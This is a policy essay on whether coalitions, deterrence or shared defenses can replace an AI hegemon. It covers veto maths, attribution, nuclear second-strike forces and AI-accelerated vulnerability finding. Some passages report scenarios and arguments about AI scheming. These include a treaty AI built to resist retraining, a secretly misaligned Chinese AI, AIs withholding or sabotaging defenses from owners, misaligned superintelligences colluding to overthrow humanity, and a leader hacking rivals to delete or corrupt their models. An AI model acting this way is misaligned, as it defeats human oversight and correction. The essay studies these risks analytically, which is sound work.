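| Watching for outbreaks | Summation | Each state detects 10 of 100 outbreaks, for a total of 100 | 90 | Monitor more themselves |
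| Withholding an AI model that helps people make pathogens | Weakest link | Nobody outside the agreement has it | Anyone can download it from the tenth state | Persuade or compel the tenth state |

The nine can still develop a vaccine, and they can make up for much of the lost monitoring with samples from travelers and sensors at their own borders. But nothing they do at home will keep the model from spreading if the tenth state publishes it. Preventing publication is the only part of the defense that may require compulsion.

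In an earlier example, limiting a capability to 100 actors kept the yearly risk at 0.1 percent. If the tenth state's decision gives 10,000 similar actors the same capability, the risk rises to nearly 10 percent. If the tenth state lets only its own residents use the model, and this adds 1,000 capable actors, the risk rises to about 1 percent. Arce and Sandler (2001) study such intermediate cases, which they call "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but do not alone determine the outcome.

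The tenth state may not need to be compelled. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who wants a weakest-link good gains nothing by leaving the work to others, because nobody else's effort can replace their own. A state that fears pandemics but lacks inspectors may therefore need money and training rather than compulsion, which is for states that do not share the goal or that expect to gain more by breaking the agreement. With a best-shot good such as a vaccine, every country may wait for another to pay for it.

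The nine can also offer benefits they can withhold. Everyone enjoys protection from a pandemic, but a coalition can refuse to sell its chips or AI services to a country that does not comply. China and Russia spent years trying to join the WTO, partly to get benefits that countries outside it missed. This method works less well on a country that makes its own chips.

A hegemon is clearly useful only when the uncooperative state is too strong for the other nine to influence, but a state that strong probably has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense against one. If he is right, a would-be hegemon could not safely coerce such a state either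 and would have to bargain with it, as the coalition does. He expects the main danger from AGI to be its help to individuals and small groups in making weapons of mass destruction, which gives rival governments a common interest in stopping them.

### Who would hold the AI and who could stop it

Proposals for a group of enforcers differ in how they distribute four powers:

| Design | Who holds the strongest AI | Who inspects | Who can stop a project | Who can veto action |
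|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of great powers | Members' governments and companies | An agency under the council | The council, through sanctions or force | Each permanent member |
| US-China duopoly | The two governments | Each government in its own bloc | Each in its own bloc, and both together elsewhere | Either government |
| Cartel of states and firms | Member states and firms | Members, using agreed technical standards | Members, by shutting violators out of markets | No one formally, but a leading member could leave |
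| Treaty-enforcing AI | The two governments, plus a system they build together | The joint system | The joint system | No one, once it is running |
| Shared computing facilities | An international organization | The organization and every member state | The organization, or in extreme cases a single state | No single state |
| Defensive laboratories | Several independent laboratories | Overseers from several countries | The laboratories defend but do not police | Depends on the rules their funders adopt |

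**A council of great powers.** Kokotajlo thinks the international coordination he wants has a reasonably good chance of working even if offense generally beats defense. He compares it to the UN Security Council to argue that it would not be a hegemon in the dangerous sense. Five of the council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. If none of them objects, the council can impose sanctions on a country or authorize force. A council for AI could use the same procedure against a state that shelters people making biological weapons, but it could take no official action against one of its own permanent members.

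In a duopoly, the United States and China could each secure the advanced chips, model weights and AI services in their own part of the world. Each would track chips from the factory to the data center, break up smuggling rings and inspect companies under its influence. They would act together against a third country that tried to build a forbidden system. Only two governments would have to agree, and they would not have to reveal everything to each other. But neither could stop the other except by threatening retaliation or sabotage.

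Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI easier to recognize, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets. In Jervis's terms, the cartel would move AI toward the safer worlds where outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It would do less to stop a terrorist from using a civilian model to develop a biological weapon.

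**A treaty-enforcing AI.** In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems design a new system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. It must put the treaty above any later order and resist attempts to retrain it. This would keep a government from abandoning the treaty if it later changed its mind, but both governments would need a way to check that the system really served the treaty. In the scenario, China's AI system is secretly misaligned, so one of the two designers cannot be trusted. Consensus-1 would also not be intent-aligned, since it would refuse its owners' orders when they conflicted with the treaty.

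**Shared computing facilities.** The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Most of the computing power for the strongest AI would go into a few secure facilities, where the organization would coordinate development. At first it would make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, when a central authority could bind member governments. The organization could halt a dangerous project by cutting off its access to chips and models. Member states would keep their own means of monitoring and stopping projects, starting with collective off-switches, so they could also stop the organization. France, the United Kingdom and the EU could start an open coalition and press the United States and China to join.

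**Defensive laboratories.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defenses against dangerous AI. If one laboratory loses control of its system, or someone uses that system to seize power, the others can still respond. The laboratories could do best-shot work, such as finding a countermeasure that everyone can use, but they would need governments to handle the weakest links.

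### Vetoes and abuse of power

Vetoes are the most obvious weakness of a council. In the UN Security Council, Russia vetoed action over Syria's use of chemical weapons and has blocked resolutions about its own invasion of Ukraine, while the United States has used its veto to protect allies. For this reason, one critic of Kokotajlo's suggestion thought a binding AGI treaty very unlikely unless the Security Council changed drastically.

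Vetoes also prevent abuse, and a simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each government judges correctly 90 percent of the time whether a project is dangerous, and the governments make their mistakes independently:

| Who decides | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| One hegemon | 90% | 10% |
| Two governments that must agree | 81% | 1% |
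| Five governments that must all agree | 59% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five governments | 99% | 0.9% |
| Any one of five governments acting alone | More than 99.9% | 41% |

The council with five vetoes almost never stops a harmless project, but it lets two in five dangerous projects continue. If any government can act alone, almost nothing dangerous gets through, but harmless projects are often stopped too. Those mistakes might be acceptable if stopping a project meant a brief pause while everyone looked at the evidence, but they would be much worse if it meant bombing a data center. A majority of three lets fewer dangerous projects continue than the hegemon does, and it also stops fewer harmless ones.

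If one of the five powers owns the project, that power will vote to continue whatever the evidence, so a council that requires unanimity will never stop it. If three votes are still enough, the other four powers will provide them about 95 percent of the time when the project is dangerous. They must then enforce the decision against a great power, which may be far harder than voting for it.

Collusion removes the advantage of a group. If the five governments always vote the same way, whether from friendship, shared ideology or a deal to divide the profits, their chances are the same as a single hegemon's. In a duopoly, one such deal is enough to remove the advantage. Adding members makes a secret deal harder to arrange, but only if the new members have real power and different interests.

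### Defection and exclusion

Governments have cheated on treaties like these for years without detection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a weapons program with roughly 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies learned its true size only from defectors. North Korea instead openly withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a bomb.

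A secret AI project might need fewer people, but it would still need chips and electricity. Inspectors could find it by tracking these as long as the strongest systems required huge data centers. Better algorithms would make this harder. If they let the same chips do ten times as much each year, a rule that covered projects with 100,000 chips would have to cover those with 10,000 a year later and 1,000 the year after that. Developers can also spread training across several sites, and counting chips does not stop people from running a stolen model. A hegemon's inspectors would face the same problems.

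A hegemon would have an advantage in responding to misuse. It would not have to persuade a partner that the evidence was good enough, or worry that the partner was protecting an ally. But its inspectors might get less cooperation, because other states would suspect them of spying. Members of a coalition may admit foreign inspectors more willingly if they can send inspectors in return.

Even if the enforcers trust each other, they could exclude everyone else from the benefits of AI. A group that controls the strongest AI could claim to be preventing terrorism while keeping medicines, wealth and military technology for itself. The political scientist John Conybeare argued in the 1980s that hegemons may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker nations. Joanne Gowa answered that concern for their reputation could restrain hegemons. A small group has the same incentive and perhaps less restraint,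 since its members can blame one another.

Outsiders who expect to be poor and powerless forever will also have more reason to build AI secretly or to shelter those who do. Admitting new members and sharing the benefits would reduce this danger but slow decisions. Stone and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in environmental agreements, where less committed members push for weaker rules. One solution is to begin with a few committed states and gradually admit others that accept the existing rules.

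### US-China talks in late 2026

A duopoly or a council would need at least the United States and China to cooperate. In September 2026 the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose of the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text the "AI Dialogue".

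On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare their methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Xi and President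 Joe Biden had made a similar agreement in November 2024, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

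The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

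As of early December 2026, the two countries have a forum for discussion, an agreed emergency channel and a statement of principle about military decisions. They have not announced joint inspections, limits on training or a plan to keep dangerous models from third parties. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The emergency channel could still help against misuse. If a criminal group attacked hospitals with a stolen model, each government could tell the other that it was not responsible and share what it knew about the attackers.

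### When an enforcing group is a hegemon under another name

Enforcers are collectively a hegemon over everyone else on the subjects where they agree. For example, if the United States and China agree to close a small country's data center, that country has no more chance of resisting them than of resisting a single superpower.

The difference between a group of enforcers and a hegemon appears when the enforcers disagree or one of them misuses its power. A group is safer than a hegemon only if its members remain able to resist one another and have interests different enough that they would sometimes do so. If one member owned nearly all the advanced chips and could defeat the others, it would be a hegemon even if the voting rules gave the others a veto.

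By this standard, a council of nuclear powers is not a hegemon, because its strongest members can refuse its orders. A US-China duopoly is not one either while the two remain rivals, but it would become one if they formed a lasting alliance against the rest of the world. The IOCCR would not have unchecked power over its member states if they could really shut down its facilities with the off-switches. If the organization learned to work around the switches, or its AI systems became strong enough to defend the facilities, it would be a hegemon. Consensus-1 comes closest to a singleton, since it is meant to persist even if its makers later want to change it. Whether it became one would depend on how much the treaty covered and whether anyone outside could challenge it.

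A group can also become a hegemony without anyone breaking the rules, if one member's AI improves faster than the others'. To prevent this, the members would have to limit the gap, perhaps by sharing some advances or slowing the leader down. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that the best defense against China's dangerous models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

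## The argument that deterrence and shared defenses are enough

A council of great powers or a duopoly still has to police everyone outside it. Some writers think independent powers could protect themselves without any enforcer, by combining against a would-be conqueror, threatening to punish attackers, or building defenses that make most attacks fail. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, for example, rejects the idea that civilization lasts only as long as a hegemon can punish rule-breakers. It points out that much everyday cooperation rests on reputation, and that rival states do not always need a third party above them to keep the peace.

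### Combining against the strongest power

According to *balance-of-power theory*, weaker states arm themselves or form alliances when another state might dominate them. They do this for their own safety, so the theory requires neither a ruler nor a shared view of how the world should work.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known modern version of this argument. The decline of Soviet and then Russian power left no country able to hold the United States in check. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz expected other powers, alone or together, to bring American power back into balance. By 2000 no coalition had formed to do this, and some scholars thought that ideas like power balancing were outdated. Waltz answered them in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*.

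Balancing doesn't guarantee peace, and it can come too late. Waltz notes in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched coalitions, and the Second on the failure of states to combine against an alliance that had grown too strong.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one dominant power is durable and peaceful. He thought the main threat to American dominance was that the United States might lose interest in world affairs. Its lead was so large that other countries would lose more by resisting it than by accepting it, and allies combine their strength less efficiently than a single state does. Past coalitions had also formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, land powers close to the countries they threatened, whereas oceans separate the United States from the other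 great powers.

*Stability* can mean either durability or peace, so *Unrest Assured*, by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, avoids the word. An AI hegemon might stay in power for centuries while treating everyone else badly, and its durability would then be part of the problem.

Wohlforth's argument also suggests that weaker powers must act early, because an alliance gains them nothing once the leader is stronger than all of them together. Distance from the leader might reassure them less than it did in the 1990s, because a cyberattack can cross an ocean instantly.

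### Whether one AI project could outrun the rest

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives reasons to expect that rivals could keep up. "Monotheism" is his name for a future in which one AI controls everything, and "polytheism" for one in which many AIs of roughly similar power coexist. He treats AI systems as independent actors, but most of his argument also applies to people who own obedient AIs.

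A project that hoped to dominate would probably rely on AI that improves itself. Millidge argues that its capability would have to double in much less time than its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and all projects improve at the same exponential rate. Its advantage then depends on the doubling time:

| Time to double capability | Leader's strength compared with a rival three months behind | Rivals needed to match the leader |
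|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 |
| 1 month | 8 times | 8 |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | About 8,000 |

The last column assumes that the rivals' strengths add up. If a small lead in intelligence outweighs a large lead in resources, as some advocates of preemption fear, a coalition would need more members or might be useless.

Millidge thinks doubling times of hours or days are unlikely. People who predicted them imagined an AI that thinks at a computer chip's speed of billions of steps a second, but today's systems produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race would train only one or two successors before others caught up. New chips and power plants also take months or years to build.

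The returns to each cycle may also shrink. Each equal gain in a language model's accuracy has required about twice the resources of the last. Algorithms have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, but the staff and money devoted to improving them may have grown exponentially. Millidge offers computer chips as a counterexample, since they improved exponentially for decades and, as far as he knows, staff and investment did not grow exponentially.

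A leader would also have to turn its advantage into control before rivals caught up. The fastest method Millidge considers is to hack their computers and delete their models or quietly corrupt their training. A biological attack on their staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long.

Even without a sudden victory, a leader might slowly pull ahead by reinvesting its profits. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players build empires. A large empire can field more soldiers, conquer more land and grow further. When several people play, however, the weaker ones usually recognize the danger and join forces, because the leader can beat any one of them but not all of them at once. AI owners could do the same by pooling their chips, sharing their best models and refusing to supply the leader.

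The comparison exaggerates how easily coalitions form. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas real governments have had slow communications and other goals. Resistance to a would-be hegemon is also a public good, so each country would like to leave it to others. Millidge thinks coalitions became the main limit on empires only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Before that, empires were more likely to fall apart from internal conflict.

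Obedient AI might remove that internal limit, because a government staffed by AI systems that never rebel or pursue their own careers could keep growing past the size at which human empires became unmanageable. Millidge also acknowledges that future AI may learn continuously, as people do, without waiting for someone to train a successor. He leans toward expecting a world of many AIs but thinks any confident prediction would be foolhardy.

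He notes that measures that stop a hostile AI from disabling its rivals also stop a well-meaning leader from disabling hostile AIs. A world with many powers would therefore have to tolerate some dangerous AI owners and contain them, much as societies contain criminals. An alliance against the strongest power does nothing to stop a small group that wants to kill people and has no hope of ruling them.

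### Punishment and the attacker's dilemma

After trying to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher with a hotel bomb in 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always." Security specialists call this asymmetry the *defender's dilemma*.

The LessWrong essay describes the reverse of the defender's dilemma, which the security specialist David Bianco calls the *attacker's dilemma*. Many attacks require a long series of steps, and the attacker has to hide every one because a defender who notices any of them can respond. A statistical model in CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) supports this for computer networks. In the model, an intrusion ends very quickly unless the intruders are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defenders are at detecting them.

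A simple formula shows when the risk of detection is enough to deter. Let G be what the attacker gains if nobody detects the attack, L the loss if somebody does, and d the chance of detection. A detected attacker gains nothing. The attack pays on average if

(1 − d) × G > d × L

which is the same as

d < G/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 90, the attack pays only when the chance of detection is below 10 percent. A moderate chance of detection can therefore deter an attacker who has a lot to lose:

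| Attacker | G | L | Detection chance above which attack does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would lose most of its business | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A government that expects mild sanctions | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A ruler who hopes to conquer the world | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |

Computer scientists have studied this kind of deterrence in detail. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) considers people who want to compute something together without revealing their private data, such as bidders who want to learn who won an auction but keep their bids secret. Researchers had usually assumed either that participants follow the rules or that they will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell added *covert adversaries*, who cheat if they expect to get away with it.

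Their protocol guarantees that anyone who tries to cheat has at least a set probability of being caught, called the deterrence factor. One participant prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation. Another opens one at random to check it and uses the other. A participant who has tampered with one copy gets caught half the time. With ten copies, the risk rises to 90 percent. The simplest version takes about twice the work of a protocol that trusts everyone to follow the rules, and much less than complete protection. But a participant who takes the risk may still cheat successfully.

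Inspectors could use random checks on data centers in a similar way. If they examine one in ten computing jobs, a single forbidden job has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, but a secret project that needs 50 jobs has only a 0.5 percent chance. The LessWrong essay likewise argues that deterrence works best when larger attacks are easier to detect. In a larger conspiracy, it is also more likely that a member will expose the plot. If each member has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a conspiracy of 100 people has a 63 percent chance of being exposed. Obedient AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of human accomplices.

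Punishment is more effective when honest participants can prove who cheated. Under the basic protocol, they may know who cheated without being able to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that they can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent person. The paper argues that public disgrace or legal action would hurt a cheater so much that even a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In the formula, raising L from 10 to 990 while G stays at 10 lowers the required chance of detection from 50 percent to 1 percent.

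The formula assumes that detection leads to punishment. Even certain detection will not deter an attacker who can destroy everyone able to retaliate, because that attacker keeps the gain and goes unpunished. Someone who expects to die and doesn't mind is equally hard to deter. Detection still helps against such a person if police can intervene before the attack, but this is prevention rather than deterrence.

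### When nobody knows who attacked

Punishment also requires knowing who attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence. The defender may miss an attack, detect one that never happened or blame the wrong party, and all three have occurred in practice. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. For more than a year, Iran blamed faulty parts and bad engineering for damage that the Stuxnet computer worm had done to its nuclear centrifuges.

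Their main finding is that attackers can hide behind one another. Suppose countries A and B attack equally often, and the clues after a new attack are twice as likely if B did it than if A did. The victim should then be 67 percent sure that B is responsible. If A usually attacks three times as often as B, the same clues should make the victim only 40 percent sure. A victim who retaliates when more than 60 percent sure would punish B in the first case but not in the second, so A's aggression makes it safer for B to attack.

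Russia appears to have exploited this. According to American authorities, its military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attacks. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a state should not try to deter one rival at a time. If the United States concentrated on China and Russia, other countries would attack more often, which would make China and Russia less suspect and encourage them to attack more too.

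Better detection can weaken deterrence if it reveals more attacks without showing who launched them. A defender does better if it announces in advance how it will respond and retaliates less after attacks whose origin is especially unclear. It should also direct its strongest threats at the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

Identifying an attacker also gets harder as more groups own AI. Investigators can closely watch five suspects, but if 10,000 groups can use the same downloaded model, evidence that the attacker used it hardly narrows the search. An engineered virus could be even harder to trace, because it might spread for weeks before anyone knew an attack had happened.

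### Forces that survive a first strike

Second-strike forces, such as missiles hidden in submarines and on mobile launchers, protect a state from an attacker who could otherwise destroy its means of retaliation. Enough must survive to do unacceptable damage, but they do not have to match the attacker's arsenal.

AI could make the weapons easier to find. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, reports that researchers have analyzed North Korean missile bases largely from commercial satellite photographs. A moderate number of radar satellites could plausibly keep almost continuous watch over most areas where mobile missiles might be hidden, and AI could search the images. If a government could also find submarines and had accurate enough missiles, a disarming first strike would become a real option, and its rivals would have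 to plan for one.

An attacker has to find all of the weapons, not just most of them. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the searches are independent, it has a 35 percent chance of finding them all. At 99 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent. If the defender also has 100 mobile launchers, each with a 99 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding everything drops to 33 percent. A state can therefore protect itself by hiding several kinds of weapon in different ways. These figures would greatly overstate the defender's safety if a single advance in sensors exposed all the submarines at once.

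In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, a state could gain an unrivaled ability to threaten and dominate others. Fearon's doubts about a reliable first strike also apply to this scenario.

Missile defense is the other way to escape retaliation. Suppose an interceptor hits its target 60 percent of the time, and the defender fires five at each incoming missile. About 1 percent of the missiles get through, so a defender facing 100 missiles needs 500 interceptors and should still expect to lose a city. If the rival builds ten more missiles, the defender needs 50 more interceptors, which is affordable only if an interceptor costs less than a fifth as much as a missile. Decoys that the defender cannot distinguish from real missiles would raise its costs further. On these illustrative numbers,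 a missile shield alone will not make a great power safe from retaliation.

A missile shield works much better if its owner strikes first, because fewer missiles are left to intercept. If the attack leaves the victim with five missiles, the attacker's 25 interceptors have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all. AI that found hidden launchers could therefore make an otherwise inadequate shield dangerous. Both sides would have reason to worry before either the shield or the ability to find launchers was complete.

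Companies and most countries have no such forces. They would have to depend on an ally willing to retaliate for them. And a small group of attackers has no capital city or army for a missile submarine to threaten.

### Defenses that make attacks fail

Buterin's defensive acceleration is a form of *deterrence by denial*, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. It also protects people when deterrence fails. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves" because hunting seems to him unworkable without a hegemon. One country's tools for hunting attackers abroad would look threatening to its neighbors, which is another example of the security dilemma. A powerful attacker could also take over a central security system and use it against the people it was meant to protect.

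A defense can be useful even if it often fails. The attacker in the earlier example needs a better than 60 percent chance of victory, so it will stay at peace if air filters, disease sensors and secure computers reduce that chance from 90 percent to 50 percent. Buterin makes this argument about an AI that would risk losing the powerful position it already holds. A terrorist who has nothing to lose might find a 50 percent chance almost as attractive as a 90 percent chance.

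Buterin's main complaint about *AI 2027* is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. His case rests on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the attacker does not control run physical security, including defense against diseases and drones.
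- The attacker cannot hack and disable all of their defenses at once.
- The attacker does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

He thinks the first depends on choices governments will make over the next few years. They could all rely on one security company or combine open-source and locally developed technology. He thinks secure software is achievable for the systems that keep people alive. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and works for them. An app in Taiwan already scans messages on a user's phone for scams and rumors. It may be enough at first for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have this help, since their decisions matter most.

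Buterin concludes that defense is unrealistic in exactly the worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he thinks blanket opposition to open models has become riskier. But he also suggests slowing the most advanced AI through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He worries that armed forces would demand an exemption, because he considers military and related actors the main source of risk.

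Spreading AI widely protects people against a would-be hegemon, but it also gives more people the means to attack. If wider access raises the number of capable actors from 1,000 to 10,000, defenses must become ten times as effective to keep the yearly risk unchanged. One compromise would be to give defenders the models first, as in Toner's adaptation buffer.

Time is the other difficulty. Buterin acknowledged in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that a long list of defensive technologies seems of little use to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years. He replied that he gives some weight to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and that society could push defensive technology perhaps fifty times harder than it does. Anyone planning to slow AI down also needs to decide how to use the extra time, and building better defenses is one option.

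### What critics say about shared defenses

Kokotajlo agrees that protecting people from attack is better than going after attackers when both are possible. But he wants to choose between them case by case, because society deals with murder by catching murderers, and it wouldn't be feasible to protect everyone so well that murder became impossible. The comparison is weaker between countries, where no police force has authority over everyone. Police also usually arrive after a murder, which a society can survive when one person has been killed, but not when the weapon is a virus that could kill billions.

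He also thinks defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would probably lose, and he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson replied that six months might be fine, because both a takeover and building physical defenses would take years. They disagree partly about how fast AI would improve. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as those behind it, compared with 64 times if capability doubles every month. They also disagree about how much an attacker would have to build in the physical world before it could win.

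Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, also argued that if the few strongest AI systems are on the same side, they will also develop the best defensive technology, and could fail to invent the defenses that would stop them or supply poor versions. Davidson suggested checking for this by asking human experts to list the most promising defenses independently, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant.

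Demski was writing about AI that deceives its owners, but owners can do the same on purpose. A company or government that planned to seize power would have strong reason to keep its best defensive tools to itself or hide weaknesses in the ones it sold. Having independent suppliers is the defense against this. The problem is much less serious for terrorism, because the leading companies and governments would be among the victims and would gain little by withholding protection.

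Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Obedient systems would not do this on their own initiative, but their owners might order them to. A balance of power would fail if the owners colluded, just as a council of governments would fail if its members did.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses in time even when they can. He asked why nobody had developed an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared. He also said that after Covid-19, governments did not close laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses against the next threat. These examples suggest that Buterin's plan needs someone to pay for protection before a disaster, which is the same public-good problem a coalition faces. They do not show that defense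 is technically impossible.

Seth Herd made the broadest objection in his reply to the essay on the attacker's dilemma. He accepts that the essay's logic might apply while AI is about as capable as people. But he objects that it assumes victims can survive an attack and punish the attacker, and that everyone acts in a limited area that others can monitor. An owner who built up forces in the hidden factories described earlier could attack with a weapon nobody had anticipated, and rivals could not monitor the factories or reach them to retaliate.

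As before, this depends on the attacker outgrowing everyone else or having a weapon that makes resources almost irrelevant. Rivals with their own superintelligences could search for the factories, but they might not know what to look for, and they could not use the punishment formula if they could not estimate d at all. Herd suggests one way to avoid this: the owners of less capable systems could agree that nobody should build a superintelligence and use their AI to help enforce the agreement, though that would bring back an enforcing group.

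### Which attackers each mechanism can stop

Most of these mechanisms work much better against rival powers than against small groups:

| Mechanism | Against a rival power | Against a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Combining against the strongest | Works if the others act while they are still stronger together | No effect |
| Threat of punishment | Works if victims can identify the attacker and survive to retaliate | Deters members who have something to lose |
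| Second-strike forces | Strong protection for nuclear states if some weapons stay hidden | No effect |
| Defenses that make attacks fail | Useful unless the attacker is far ahead | The main protection, including against people willing to die |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI takes control, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values and may be able to protect it, though people could still become casualties of wars among the rest.

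The same reasoning applies to owners. Suppose one potential owner in ten is ruthless. A hegemon chosen at random would have a 10 percent chance of being ruthless, and nobody could resist it. A hundred independent owners would include about ten ruthless ones, whom the other ninety could oppose. Having many owners is therefore safer if the danger is conquest. But if any one owner could release a virus that the others could not stop, a hundred owners would be far more dangerous than one.

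Punishment can still reduce the burden on other defenses. In the earlier example with 10,000 capable actors, defenders had to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to keep the yearly risk at 0.1 percent. If fear of punishment prevented nine in ten attempts, defenders would have to stop only 99 in 100 of the rest. But if half of would-be attackers did not care about punishment, defenders would still have to stop at least 998 in 1,000.

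The case that no hegemon is needed is therefore fairly strong for rivalry among nuclear powers, provided that no power gains a huge lead and some weapons remain hidden. For attacks by small groups, the case depends almost entirely on whether defenses can make the attacks fail, and that may differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks.

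## Evidence from cyberattack and cyberdefense

Software is a good test of whether defenses can make attacks fail, because attackers and defenders already use AI and researchers can measure some of the results. Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw in a program. An attacker who finds the flaw writes an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of it, while a developer who finds it writes a *patch*, a correction that users then have to install.

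### How AI changes each side's work

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks ran an AI system on 3,915 open-source projects. In two months it reported 14,090 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), and only 85 matched flaws already documented. About 92 percent of the reported flaws were of kinds that older automated tools usually miss, because those tools look for crashes and these flaws don't cause them. Outsiders cannot check the total because the company has not named the affected projects.

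AI also helps people write exploits. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Even a patch can help an attacker, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows roughly where the flaw was. Finding a flaw this way takes much less work than finding it from scratch and does not require the strongest model. Epoch AI's Firefox example showed that an open model can already do this before users receive the update.

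Defenders can use AI to write patches too, but people still have to test them and get them installed. Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. The following table gives the share of machines that are still unprotected when an exploit is ready, assuming that machines install the patch at random times around the average delay.

| Time to write an exploit | Average delay of 55 days | Average delay of 7 days | Average delay of 6 hours |
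|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 58% | 1% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 88% | 37% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 98% | 87% | 2% |

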